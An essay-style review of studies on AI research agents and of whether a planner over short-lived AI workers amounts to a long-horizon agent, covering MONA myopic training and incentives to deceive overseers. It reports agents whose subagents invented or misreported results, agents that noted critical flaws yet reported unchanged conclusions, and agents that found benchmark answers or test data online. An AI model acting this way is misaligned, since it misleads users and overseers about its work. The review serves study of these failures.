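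The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. No human researcher worked under the same limits, so the grades do not show how much a person could have done in six days.

### How the agents gave up their first ideas

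The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on data it had altered. It still had more than 100 hours left, but it decided to argue that no such alarm could work instead of looking for a seventh approach or testing one of the six properly. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent then put its paper through ten rounds of AI review and got a "weak reject" every time.

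The trout team changed its research question after finding out what had killed the fish. The alarm agent switched because it had failed to answer its original question, and its failed attempts already seemed to answer the new one.

The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. It hoped to show that the traits would carry over to behaviour it had not trained, but an early test showed no such effect. The agent made the lack of carry-over its main finding and repeated the test on larger models. After a bad review it ran stronger experiments, and a fair comparison with a rival method then overturned the paper's main claim.

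Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. David Africa, who co-wrote the persona paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Each agent had started with its boldest idea and tended to reject ideas after weak tests, so it was left with the least interesting one. After that, both agents mostly changed their methods, by rerunning experiments and adding checks. The one exception came late, when Kirgis and colleagues extended the original five-day deadline by a day and the persona agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed.

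A reviewing agent that saw only the paper reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that human graders raised later, such as that the research agent had picked the persona traits by hand. So a newcomer could tell what was wrong from the written record alone. But the reviews listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the research agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. They rarely gave the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed approaches, though they could have.

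Parts of the set-up discouraged a new start. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may be why the alarm agent wrote up a negative result. They were not allowed to write during the first 48 hours, but an assistant agent could waive this rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. A software fault also forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and five in the persona run, and each restart erased some of the agent's memory of the work. But each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so a lack of money doesn't explain why they stopped exploring.

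Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the software the company provides for it, and added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent spent most of its $3,000 budget trying new hypotheses and had too little left to test its chosen one properly. The money ran out in just over two days. Unlike the earlier agent, which had mostly done without one, it found a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between settings, but it also ended with a negative finding and no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues count this as nearly the same set of failures. However, the two agents budgeted badly in opposite ways, so giving up too soon cannot explain both runs.

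### Newer models on 15 scientific problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine agents, including newer models, on a wider range of science. They asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to suggest a follow-up to one of their own papers and to list the conditions it would have to meet. About half of the 15 problems were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agents saw all the conditions in advance and had no time limit. If an agent stopped, the software restarted it up to five times to check and improve its work.

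None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, which required, among other things, that the paper match the code and recorded results. The table shows how many papers passed the whole check and the average share of conditions each agent met.

| Model | Papers passing the integrity check, out of 15 | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
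| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| Three Chinese open-weight models | 0 each | 54–65% | 44–53% |

Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did much better than Opus 4.8, the model Kirgis and colleagues used in their main runs, but Opus 5 and Fable 5 also failed the integrity check on every paper. GPT-6 Astra also judged all 135 papers, so its lead may be partly due to favouritism. No paper was valid, partly because the standard was strict. For 128 papers, the agent omitted or inadequately completed a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the tests. Only 83 papers missed a scientific target set by the scientists, so the other 52 failed for other reasons.

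All 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity check, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the same model had misrepresented its results. One likely reason is that a single mismatch was enough to fail the check. Another may be that Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to verify its assistants' work. The main agent caught five results that the assistants had invented or misreported.

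To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a poorer solution instead of going back. In one such run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one with 80% of the data but lost to it with all of the data. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent noted that it also needed too much data and did worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it would transfer. The agent then wrote the paper around these failures.

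Lee and colleagues say the 64 audited runs were sampled from 105 papers, but also that they cover all nine agents, which produced 135 papers. A total of 105 would match the seven agents other than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so the audit may provide little evidence about whether these two newest models are better at going back.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found that agents notice problems without acting on them. It examined 800 runs on 100 tasks, with models that included Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down and reported the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge counted these failures and agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues are less confident about failures of this type than about those that leave a clear contradiction in the files.

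One of their agents was scored on its average across six problems. It correctly saw that its −12.1 on a fluid-flow problem was the main reason its average was low. It tried that problem once more, then returned to one where it had already beaten the reference solution and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the −12.1 would have raised it by about 1. The agent thought the data were too limited for a better result on the fluid-flow problem, and it may have been right.

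Fei and colleagues suggest that better software could prevent some of these failures. If an agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, the software could reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. But if the agent never thought of a second hypothesis, such a check would find nothing in its files. They attribute that failure to the model itself, although they did not test any repairs.

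### Evidence that agents ignore

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues looked at what agents do with each result. They collected more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. In 68% of the runs they analysed, the agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. The agent revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26% of runs.

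These figures are shares of runs, some of which may never have produced a refutation, so the 26% does not mean that agents ignored three quarters of the refutations they met. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine procedures (82%) than in work that required testing hypotheses (60%), perhaps because routine procedures produce many results that nobody needs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, none released after September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in each run.

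In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. For routine tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. For identifying molecules or ions, the record helped only when it included nearly everything up to the answer. On these identification tasks, at least with the models tested, an agent could finish a nearly complete run but could not choose the next step from halfway through.

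*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether agents would doubt false results. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which the agent chooses a topic, proposes a study, receives a result and decides whether to repeat the study, move on or conclude. Some of the results were plausible but invented, and contradicted the paper. When Cui showed models these false results on their own and asked whether the results were valid, many models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. During the game, agents sometimes repeated fewer than half of the studies that had given false results. Cui concludes that a long inquiry weakens a model's judgement.

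That comparison makes the agents look worse than they are, because they hardly ever repeated a study whose result was true. An agent that repeated 40% of the studies with false results and 2% of those with true ones would be telling them apart much better than a coin would, even though 40% is less than half. The models, which included o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also old by now. A human scientist might not doubt a plausible result either until it failed to recur.

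*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested newer models and came closer to showing why agents ignore evidence. Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions that an agent can answer by analysing data on individual cells. They edited the data so that the evidence for the correct answer either disappeared or pointed to a different answer. In one run, they deleted the gene that identifies one cell type from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose that gene as "the only option left".

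When evidence was missing, Claude models, including Opus 5.5, reported that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed the reversed evidence 61% of the time. Most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, though someone who knows biology might have good reason to distrust data that contradict it.

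Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, so the agents had the same evidence but could no longer rely on what they remembered about each gene. The agents now followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They had therefore been able to analyse the data before, and their prior knowledge had probably been overriding the result. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" also more than halved the credit that Claude agents received for keeping the original answer after the evidence was gone, so part of that problem came from a test that gave them no way to say they didn't know.

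### Sorting a failure before responding to it

Suppose an agent is developing a new way to forecast sales, and after five attempts the forecasts are no better. The idea may be wrong, the experiment may be measuring the wrong thing, or the program may contain a mistake. Most agents write one comment on what went wrong and act on it, so they may keep adjusting a program whose underlying idea is bad. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a system that considers several explanations before acting.

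SAGE begins by checking whether the experiment produced any measurement. If it didn't, SAGE repairs the program. If it did, SAGE summarises how the results changed from one attempt to the next. One of the figures it uses is

decay = 1 − (last improvement ÷ first improvement).

If the first change improved the forecast by four points and the last by 0.4, the decay is 0.9, which suggests that further changes will help little.

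A language model then proposes three to five explanations, each of which must cite evidence from the run and attribute the result to either the method or the design of the experiment. A separate critic checks the explanations, corrects their categories and scores how serious each problem would be. A fixed rule then determines the response from the explanation with the highest score. SAGE makes a small adjustment or none for a minor problem, redesigns a faulty experiment, and repairs a faulty method. It replaces the hypothesis only if the fault is fatal.

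SAGE has a further check that would have helped the agents in the shadow evaluations. If another judge is at least 60% confident that the experiment worked but gave a weak or negative result, SAGE may refine the hypothesis but not discard it. When SAGE does discard a hypothesis, it keeps a description of the failure and compares new hypotheses with it to avoid proposing the same thing again. It may discard hypotheses up to two times.

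This rule is a contingent plan for types of failure rather than particular results. It avoids the huge tree of branches described earlier, because even an unforeseen failure will usually be a failure of hypothesis, design or implementation. However, a language model still has to think of the new hypothesis.

SAGE obtained usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, while the same system without these steps did so on five. Two of the simpler system's failures came from unrelated technical faults. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine out of ten and the simpler system on five. In one case, SAGE repaired a forecasting program that had never run, found that one of the program's error scores was implausibly high, and traced this to a mistake in the formula.

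Most of the simpler system's failures were programs that did not run or measured nothing, and SAGE replaced its hypothesis on only two topics. The results are therefore better evidence that SAGE can fix broken experiments than that it can choose a new direction. The simpler system also tried to refine its work at most twice, so some of SAGE's advantage may come from making more attempts. An AI reviewer applying conference standards gave papers from both systems only 2 or 3 out of 10. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the papers sometimes named methods or datasets the programs had not used.

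*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a different repair, a Hypothesis Evolution Protocol that gives each hypothesis its own entry with a probability of being true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported when the probability is 0.8 or above and as refuted when it is 0.2 or below.

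They tried the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures are favored in a computer model of atomic forces, and why. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. A revised version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then turned to a different part of the crystal and found an exception that became part of its final rule. A newcomer could have learned from the record which explanations had failed and why, which would not have been possible with most of the written records in earlier cases.

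An ordinary agent that planned, acted and planned again spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. But it had no register to update, so this comparison shows that the protocol changes what an agent records but does not show that it improves the answers. Takahara and Mizoguchi also note that the evidence never overturned a hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7. Either the agent gave high probabilities only to good hypotheses or it did not test those hypotheses hard enough.

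### AI-led work in which the plan changed

These failures should be weighed against projects in which an AI system changed its plan and succeeded. The clearest case so far is Claude's theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, which began when one agent, without a person choosing that step, gave up its assigned approach and counted something else. Work on the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis also changed course, under a mathematician's direction.

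The mathematical agents had a great advantage over the alarm agent, because anyone who knew the field could check their argument line by line. The alarm agent's conclusion depended on whether it had tried enough approaches, which can't be checked that way. The mathematical project also had many agents trying different approaches, so one agent's failure did not push the whole project towards a negative result. But it used an unreleased model, so we can't say how much of its success came from this arrangement.

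Some systems choose their own research questions. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, gave GPT-4o a dataset without a research question and had it pursue surprising results. Their program prompts the model several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, first before the test and then again with the result provided. A result counts as a surprise if the model's average belief crosses 50%. Suppose the model answers yes eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. By the program's formula, its belief falls from 9/12, or 75%, to 10/22, or about 45%, so the result counts as a surprise. The program then devotes more of its tests to hypotheses related to those that have produced surprises, while still trying others.

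When each method was limited to 500 hypotheses, this one found 5% to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching. About two thirds of the findings that surprised the model also surprised human experts. Like KEKADA, the system can respond to results nobody foresaw, and it can do so without a fixed question. But Agarwal and colleagues measured surprise, not value, and a surprising pattern in a dataset may still be unimportant or a coincidence.

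AI companies also report that their own agents do much more than these evaluations suggest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. Even if the figure is right, it does not contradict the shadow evaluations, because people supervised the work and could step in when a project needed a new direction. Much AI research also consists of improving a score that a computer can calculate, and Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts.

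Outsiders cannot easily check how well Anthropic's best models would do on open questions about AI. Kirgis and colleagues left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. A poor result would have reflected the restriction as well as any lack of ability.

### Whether training is to blame

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that training limits AI scientists in ways that larger models and better software alone will not fix. Models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of the tacit knowledge of the laboratory, so the training data contains few examples of researchers deciding to abandon a hypothesis. Developers then train the models to give answers that people prefer, which tends to make the answers more alike. When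 Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models for scientific hypotheses, the models gave similar ones.

Bisht and colleagues also think that AI draws research towards questions with plenty of data and an easily measured result. Someone looking for a better battery material can ask a system to maximise ionic conductivity, but first has to decide whether conductivity is what limits batteries. Their argument covers only the natural sciences, where tests are slow and hard to interpret, and they accept that AI can work more independently in mathematics.

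Their explanation that training data lacks failures fits the alarm agent, which rejected good ideas after poor tests. A lack of original ideas fits less well, because the graders thought the agents had started much as the graders themselves had. None of these studies isolates the effect of training. To do that, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with records of abandoned projects and one without, and compare how well they decide when to start again. An older experiment that Bisht and colleagues cite is somewhat encouraging. In 2016, a program trained on records that included a laboratory's unpublished failures predicted the right conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

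They recommend that future systems keep a lasting record of beliefs and of objectives that can shift during an investigation. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol already keeps a record of beliefs, but its research question comes from the user's instructions and stays the same throughout.

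## Whether a lasting planner over short-term AI workers is itself a long-horizon agent

An AI research system can keep a project going for hours or days even if each of its workers does one small task and stops. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific built with academic collaborators, works this way. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe sessions of up to 12 hours in which about 200 short agent runs share their findings. No worker follows the project from beginning to end, but the system pursues one objective throughout and changes direction along the way. Such a system might make discoveries that need re-planning without being the kind of long-horizon agent that worries safety researchers, or it might be that kind of agent, assembled from short-term workers.

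### How Kosmos chooses its next tasks

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos works in cycles. In each cycle it starts up to ten agents, each of which analyses data or searches the literature for one assigned task. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a "world model", a structured store of the run's findings. To plan the next cycle, it queries this store and proposes new tasks that should serve the objective. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, which together produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers.

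In one run, Kosmos's objective was to explain why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease first builds up, are vulnerable in ageing brains. Kosmos compared them with sturdier neurons in mice and found that one gene, *Atp10a*, was more active in the vulnerable cells. It then searched the literature and found that the gene makes a flippase, an enzyme that helps to keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. The gene's activity fell with age, so Kosmos tested whether other flippases made up for the loss. They did not, and nine of them had also declined.

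Kosmos then proposed that one of these fats reaches the outside of the ageing neuron, where it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. It next checked the immune cells and found that their genes for this task had become more active. The research question stayed the same, but each result changed the subgoal. Nobody would have had this reason to check the immune cells before learning about the flippases. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in another laboratory's data. However, gene activity alone doesn't prove that immune cells eat these neurons.

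### How accurate the reports were

Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them, and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. Judging from these percentages, there were only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the last figure is very uncertain. Accuracy on interpretations is also the most relevant to re-planning, because a planner has to interpret results before it can choose what to do next.

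Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They did not measure whether it had chosen the most useful analyses. Academic groups that worked with the company estimated that they would have needed about six months to produce the findings of a 20-cycle run. They also judged that longer runs produced more valuable findings. In three of the seven runs that Mitchener and colleagues describe, Kosmos reproduced findings that researchers had already made.

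Running Kosmos for more cycles did not always produce a better report. In a 35-cycle run on Alzheimer's disease, the report from cycle 8 was more cohesive than the one from cycle 35. The scientists wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report and had Kosmos write a final version that drew on all 35 cycles. Kosmos does not let people intervene during a run, so the scientists could choose what to emphasise only afterwards.

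### A successor that asks a scientist to choose

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds and can pause after each one for a scientist's decision. In each round, a "director" agent tests one hypothesis by sending tasks to other agents. The system then updates a written memory of its findings, and another agent suggests hypotheses for the next round. The scientist can select, edit or replace these hypotheses, and can question an agent that searches the full record. The system can also run without a scientist and choose its own hypotheses.

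An astronomer used the system for 16 rounds to identify nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements. Early on, the astronomer repeatedly switched priority between separating near galaxies from far ones and estimating each galaxy's distance. In round six, a simple model that used only five brightness measurements surprisingly beat early models that also used the images. In round nine, the system introduced a model that combined images and brightness more effectively. The astronomer later decided when to stop. On a separate test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best combined model scored 0.971, compared with 0.954 for images alone and 0.900 for brightness alone.

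Queen and colleagues also compared several systems on two tasks with measurable answers: classifying stars whose brightness varies and predicting how mutations affect proteins.

| System | Stars: average accuracy across types | Proteins: median correlation with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent with a scientist | Not tested | 0.551 |
| DiscoveryAgent alone | 86.2% | 0.531 |
| Kosmos | 85.1% | Excluded |
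| Coding agent told to keep working towards a fixed goal | 84.1% | 0.530 |
| Coding agent given one session | 80.9% | −0.096 |

DiscoveryAgent's lead over Kosmos on the stars could be due to chance, as could its lead over the persistent coding agent on the proteins when DiscoveryAgent worked alone. It did better with a scientist than alone on 134 of 217 protein datasets, but Queen and colleagues do not credit the scientist with the whole improvement, because the runs used different models and budgets. They excluded Kosmos from the protein comparison because it had found the benchmark's answers on the internet. DiscoveryAgent had also downloaded test data when working alone, so they restored the project to its state after round five and repeated the later rounds.

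Another successor relies on longer memory instead of a scientist's decisions. *InternAgent-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system with separate stores for strategies, past episodes and general knowledge, which it updates after each cycle and uses in later ones. The paper lists Kosmos among the systems that cannot run persistently, even though Kosmos keeps a world model throughout a 12-hour run.

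### The argument that the planner must be an agent

Suppose a laboratory wants AI to do open-ended research but does not want any AI system to have long-horizon agency. It might give every task to a short-horizon worker and let a system like Kosmos plan the tasks. There is an argument in four steps that this cannot work:

1. In some research, useful subgoals appear only midway.
2. Someone or something must then choose them from the accumulated results.
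3. Choosing them well requires aiming at the distant outcome.
4. Whatever aims at a distant outcome and adjusts its course accordingly has long-horizon agency.

If all four claims are true, dividing the work only moves the agency from the workers to the planner.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a closely related argument in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argues that imagining an AI system that succeeds at long tasks without having more wants is "to imagine a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He uses "want" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which the system keeps returning to some target despite the obstacles it meets, whether or not it feels anything.

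### Whether someone could list the subgoals at the start

Queen and colleagues tested this on a small scale in a study of genes and autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body. A computational biologist steered DiscoveryAgent through several hypotheses that failed. In round five, the system proposed looking at "relay genes", which are regulated by many genes and regulate many others. These genes were more likely than others to be linked to autoimmune disease.

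For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 100 hypotheses about the same data. Only one combined the two kinds of connection. It predicted that relay genes would reveal which of several neighbouring genes causes a disease, but later analyses did not support this. A fixed plan to test all 100 would therefore have come close to the discovery but missed it. Someone who tested the failed prediction might then have found the correct version, but that would have been re-planning. One list from one model is limited evidence, though it agrees with the flippase case and many of the historical ones.

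The claim covers only some research. A laboratory running a search like Ehrlich's, where everyone knows what a success will look like, can use short-horizon workers and a fixed plan.

### Whether the planner has to stay

Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Embodied Science* that long-horizon discovery requires "persistent goal management" and memory that connects one cycle to the next. But a written record can supply the memory, with the goal as its first line. A fresh AI instance could read the record, propose one step and stop, and another instance could do the same after the next result. Fresh copies of KEKADA could have taken over from one another in this way.

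A fresh planner has no failed approach of its own to defend. This could make it more willing to change course than current research agents, which often notice a serious flaw and carry on. But it lacks anything earlier workers knew and did not write down, such as how short to keep a laser's electrical lead. It also has to read the record every time, which could mean summaries of 190 tasks by the last cycle of a 20-cycle Kosmos run.

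A system can also choose less carefully if it tries several tasks at once. If each of ten possible tasks has an independent 20% chance of being useful, one picked at random will usually not be, but running all ten gives an 89% chance that at least one is useful, though someone still has to recognise it. If each task leads to ten more, there will be 100 in the next cycle and 1,000 in the one after, so the planner soon has to choose again.

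So something must choose from the results, but it need not be the same thing each time.

### Predicting what will help and trying to bring it about

Choosing a good next step seems to require considering where it will lead. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), on AI agents in cosmology, defines autonomous discovery as a search for the policy with the highest expected value over the whole sequence of actions and observations. On this definition, a step chosen without considering the final outcome can be good only by luck.

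However, a planner can take an outcome into account without trying to bring it about. A chess coach can suggest the best move for White and then the best reply for Black by predicting what would help each player. An AI system might likewise suggest the best experiment for finding out why trout die, and then advise on how to raise a hatchery's profits. If its advice changes completely when the goal in the question changes, the goal probably came from the question. But if its advice on both questions keeps favouring something else, such as more computing power for itself than either task needs, the system may have an aim of its own.

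Soares could reply that giving advice on one position is easier than getting through months of surprises. A system that repeatedly overcomes unforeseen obstacles must be good at getting back on course, and training it to do this might also give it a stable aim. Carlsmith's tentative view that training on longer tasks makes distant aims somewhat more likely partly supports him. But that view is about training, and it does not show that a planner asked for one step at a time must have such an aim.

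A planner can make some useful choices without considering the final outcome. KEKADA and AUTODISCOVERY, for example, follow surprises. But when there are too many surprises to follow, as in the immunology laboratory, the planner needs information about the distant goal, which someone can write down for it.

### Whether short-lived parts can add up to an agent

A fresh instance that proposes one experiment chooses it for its distant effects but does not stay to adjust the course. Kosmos as a whole does both, because it selects tasks to serve its objective and selects different ones after seeing the results. The argument's conclusion is therefore correct in the sense that Kosmos has long-horizon agency, by the definition used here, for up to 12 hours, even if none of its parts does.

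Whether that is worrying depends on the whole system's incentives. The incentive Cohen and colleagues feared, to deceive people and resist their control, could arise among short-lived planners if developers trained them on the final result of each project. Training would then favour any proposal that tended to improve the final score, including one that made the result look better than it was, even though the planner that made the proposal would no longer be running when the project was scored. Training each planner only on people's judgement of its own proposal avoids this incentive to plan for later scores.

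The written record can also contain an aim that nobody gave the current planner, as it did when newer language models took over an older model's trading game. Similarly, a department may renew a project every year because last year's budget included it, even if no one there would start it today.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, suggest separating two jobs to prevent this. A fast process would keep the work on its current goal, for instance by regularly repeating the original instructions. A slower one would revise the goal or ask a person, but only when the work kept failing. They think that combining the two jobs leads either to rigidity or to uncontrolled drift. In a research project, a fresh AI planner might be free to change subgoals while only a person could change the research question. Someone would have to decide what counted as a subgoal and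 what belonged to the research question, and the fisheries agency and the trout team would have decided differently.

### Rewarding a planner for approval of one step

Myopic training is the most developed proposal for a planner that looks ahead without being rewarded for distant results. In MONA, the system learns to choose the action *a* in a situation *s* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

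where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained in this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, so it may learn to make a proposal sound better than it is.

For this to work, the overseer must judge a proposal without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on the outcome, using a language model that reviewed loan applications and was supposed to ignore each applicant's nationality. When they based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of a model reached after each review, nationality began to affect the decisions again. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it rewarded its AI planner whenever an experiment succeeded. It could consult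 other experts or even a prediction market first, but it would have to reward the proposal rather than the result.

A strict overseer might approve a step only if she can see how she would finish the project from there herself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, and that it will often be better to approve any step she can see would be useful if the system carries on with the project. An overseer of the trout project could then approve the thermometers because warm water can kill fish, without knowing what she would do if the water were too warm.

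Even this looser rule limits the planner to ideas whose promise the overseer can see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In research, Capecchi's NIH reviewers were experts and had his full proposal, but they advised him to drop his method for altering genes. A planner rewarded for their approval would have learned not to suggest the method.

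The overseer's estimates don't have to be perfect. In a simple grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to them and still found settings where the system did the task well without cheating. But the larger the errors, the further ahead the system had to look, and looking further ahead made cheating more likely. A weak overseer therefore gives developers a reason to lengthen the system's horizon, even though they wanted to keep it short.

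A machine could replace the human overseer only if it had training data. Heath trained one to predict how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour and how likely to cheating, and used the difference as the approval. This was possible because the right behaviour in that small world was already known. Nobody can label the right next steps for a research question that is still open, although examples from finished projects might help.

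### Bounded services and short-lived copies

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that AI could do very advanced work as a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. Re-planning could be one of these services. A laboratory might send it the record and get back five possible experiments with their costs, and a scientist would choose among them. Drexler does not deny that people will also build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated".

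Whether the whole system is a long-horizon agent depends largely on what connects the services. If a scientist reads the five suggestions and picks one, she is the persistent re-planner. If a program sends the top suggestion to another service and returns the result to the first, the laboratory has built something like Kosmos, possibly from exactly the same services.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" was a forerunner of MONA, has suggested a different way to divide the thinking. A person with a hard question could pass parts of it to copies of herself, who would each work for a short time and could pass smaller parts to other copies. AI systems would stand in for the copies. To choose the next experiment, one copy might summarise the results, another might list explanations, and a third might estimate costs. If each copy asked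 five others and the questions passed down three levels, 156 copies would contribute to a single decision, and none would need to keep working after finishing its own short task.

This method requires whoever delegates to ask a question that makes sense by itself, whereas each programmer in Ought's relay inherited the whole puzzle. One of the relay's players had found self-contained jobs the easiest to pick up. The method would have trouble with a clue that nobody thought to ask about, such as the one Dufay found by bringing glass and copal together.

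Neither proposal shows that the whole system lacks agency. If a tree of copies chooses an experiment every week for a year, basing each choice on earlier results, it is adjusting its course towards a distant outcome. Its advocates hope that the person at the top chose that outcome and can change it.

### Whether competition favours lasting agents

Even if these arrangements work, laboratories may not keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only advise people. One reason is that the person becomes the slowest step. If a project alternates between a day of computing and a day of waiting for a scientist's decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the project's speed.

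Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players still contributed a good deal by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the experiments take. If an experiment on mice lasts 90 days, a scientist who takes a day to choose the next one adds about 1% to the project. In computational research, the delay matters much more. Scientists using DiscoveryAgent also often had to decide what counted as a good result, whereas chess has a clear winner. An economist kept correcting the system because it tried to identify causes when the aim was to describe a trend. The computational biologist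 compared using it to supervising a new graduate student and had to rewrite many of its hypotheses before they made biological sense.

But the scientist's choice is not always well informed. In round three of the same project, DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion. An audit found the error only after the research was over.

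Branwen's other main reason is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data. A medical trial that can stop early, for example, often needs fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting helps. The point about data is a strong argument against fixed plans but a weaker one for lasting agents, because a fresh planner that chooses the next experiment from the latest results also chooses its own data. And an agent that could limit itself to advice may not do so, which is what worries the safety researchers.

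### One project under five arrangements

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to miss their appointments, so that it can phone them first. The plan for the six-week project is to spend week one cleaning the hospital's records, week two building a program that predicts missed appointments, week three testing it, weeks four and five improving it, and week six listing the patients to phone.

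In week one, when someone calls to request the records, a receptionist mentions that her clinic has changed its printing firm. That same week, whoever cleans the records deletes 400 of them because their appointment letters are dated after the appointments, and notes only "400 faulty entries removed".

In week three, it unexpectedly turns out that patients at the receptionist's clinic miss 30% of their appointments, compared with 10% elsewhere, and that their age and history make hardly any difference. Nobody knows yet that the printing firm has been sending their letters too late.

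Under a fixed plan, the worker in week three reports how accurate the program is and leaves. The next worker makes it more accurate by adding each patient's clinic to its data. Every worker does a good job, but by week six the hospital has a very good list of people to phone, many of whom would have come if their letters had arrived.

A human re-planner reads the results at the end of each week. She made the call in week one, so when she sees the clinic's figures she remembers the printing firm and has a worker check the posting dates. She also asks the hospital whether it would rather fix the letters than predict who will miss an appointment. This works only if the week's summary mentions the clinic. The project also has to wait over the weekend for her decision.

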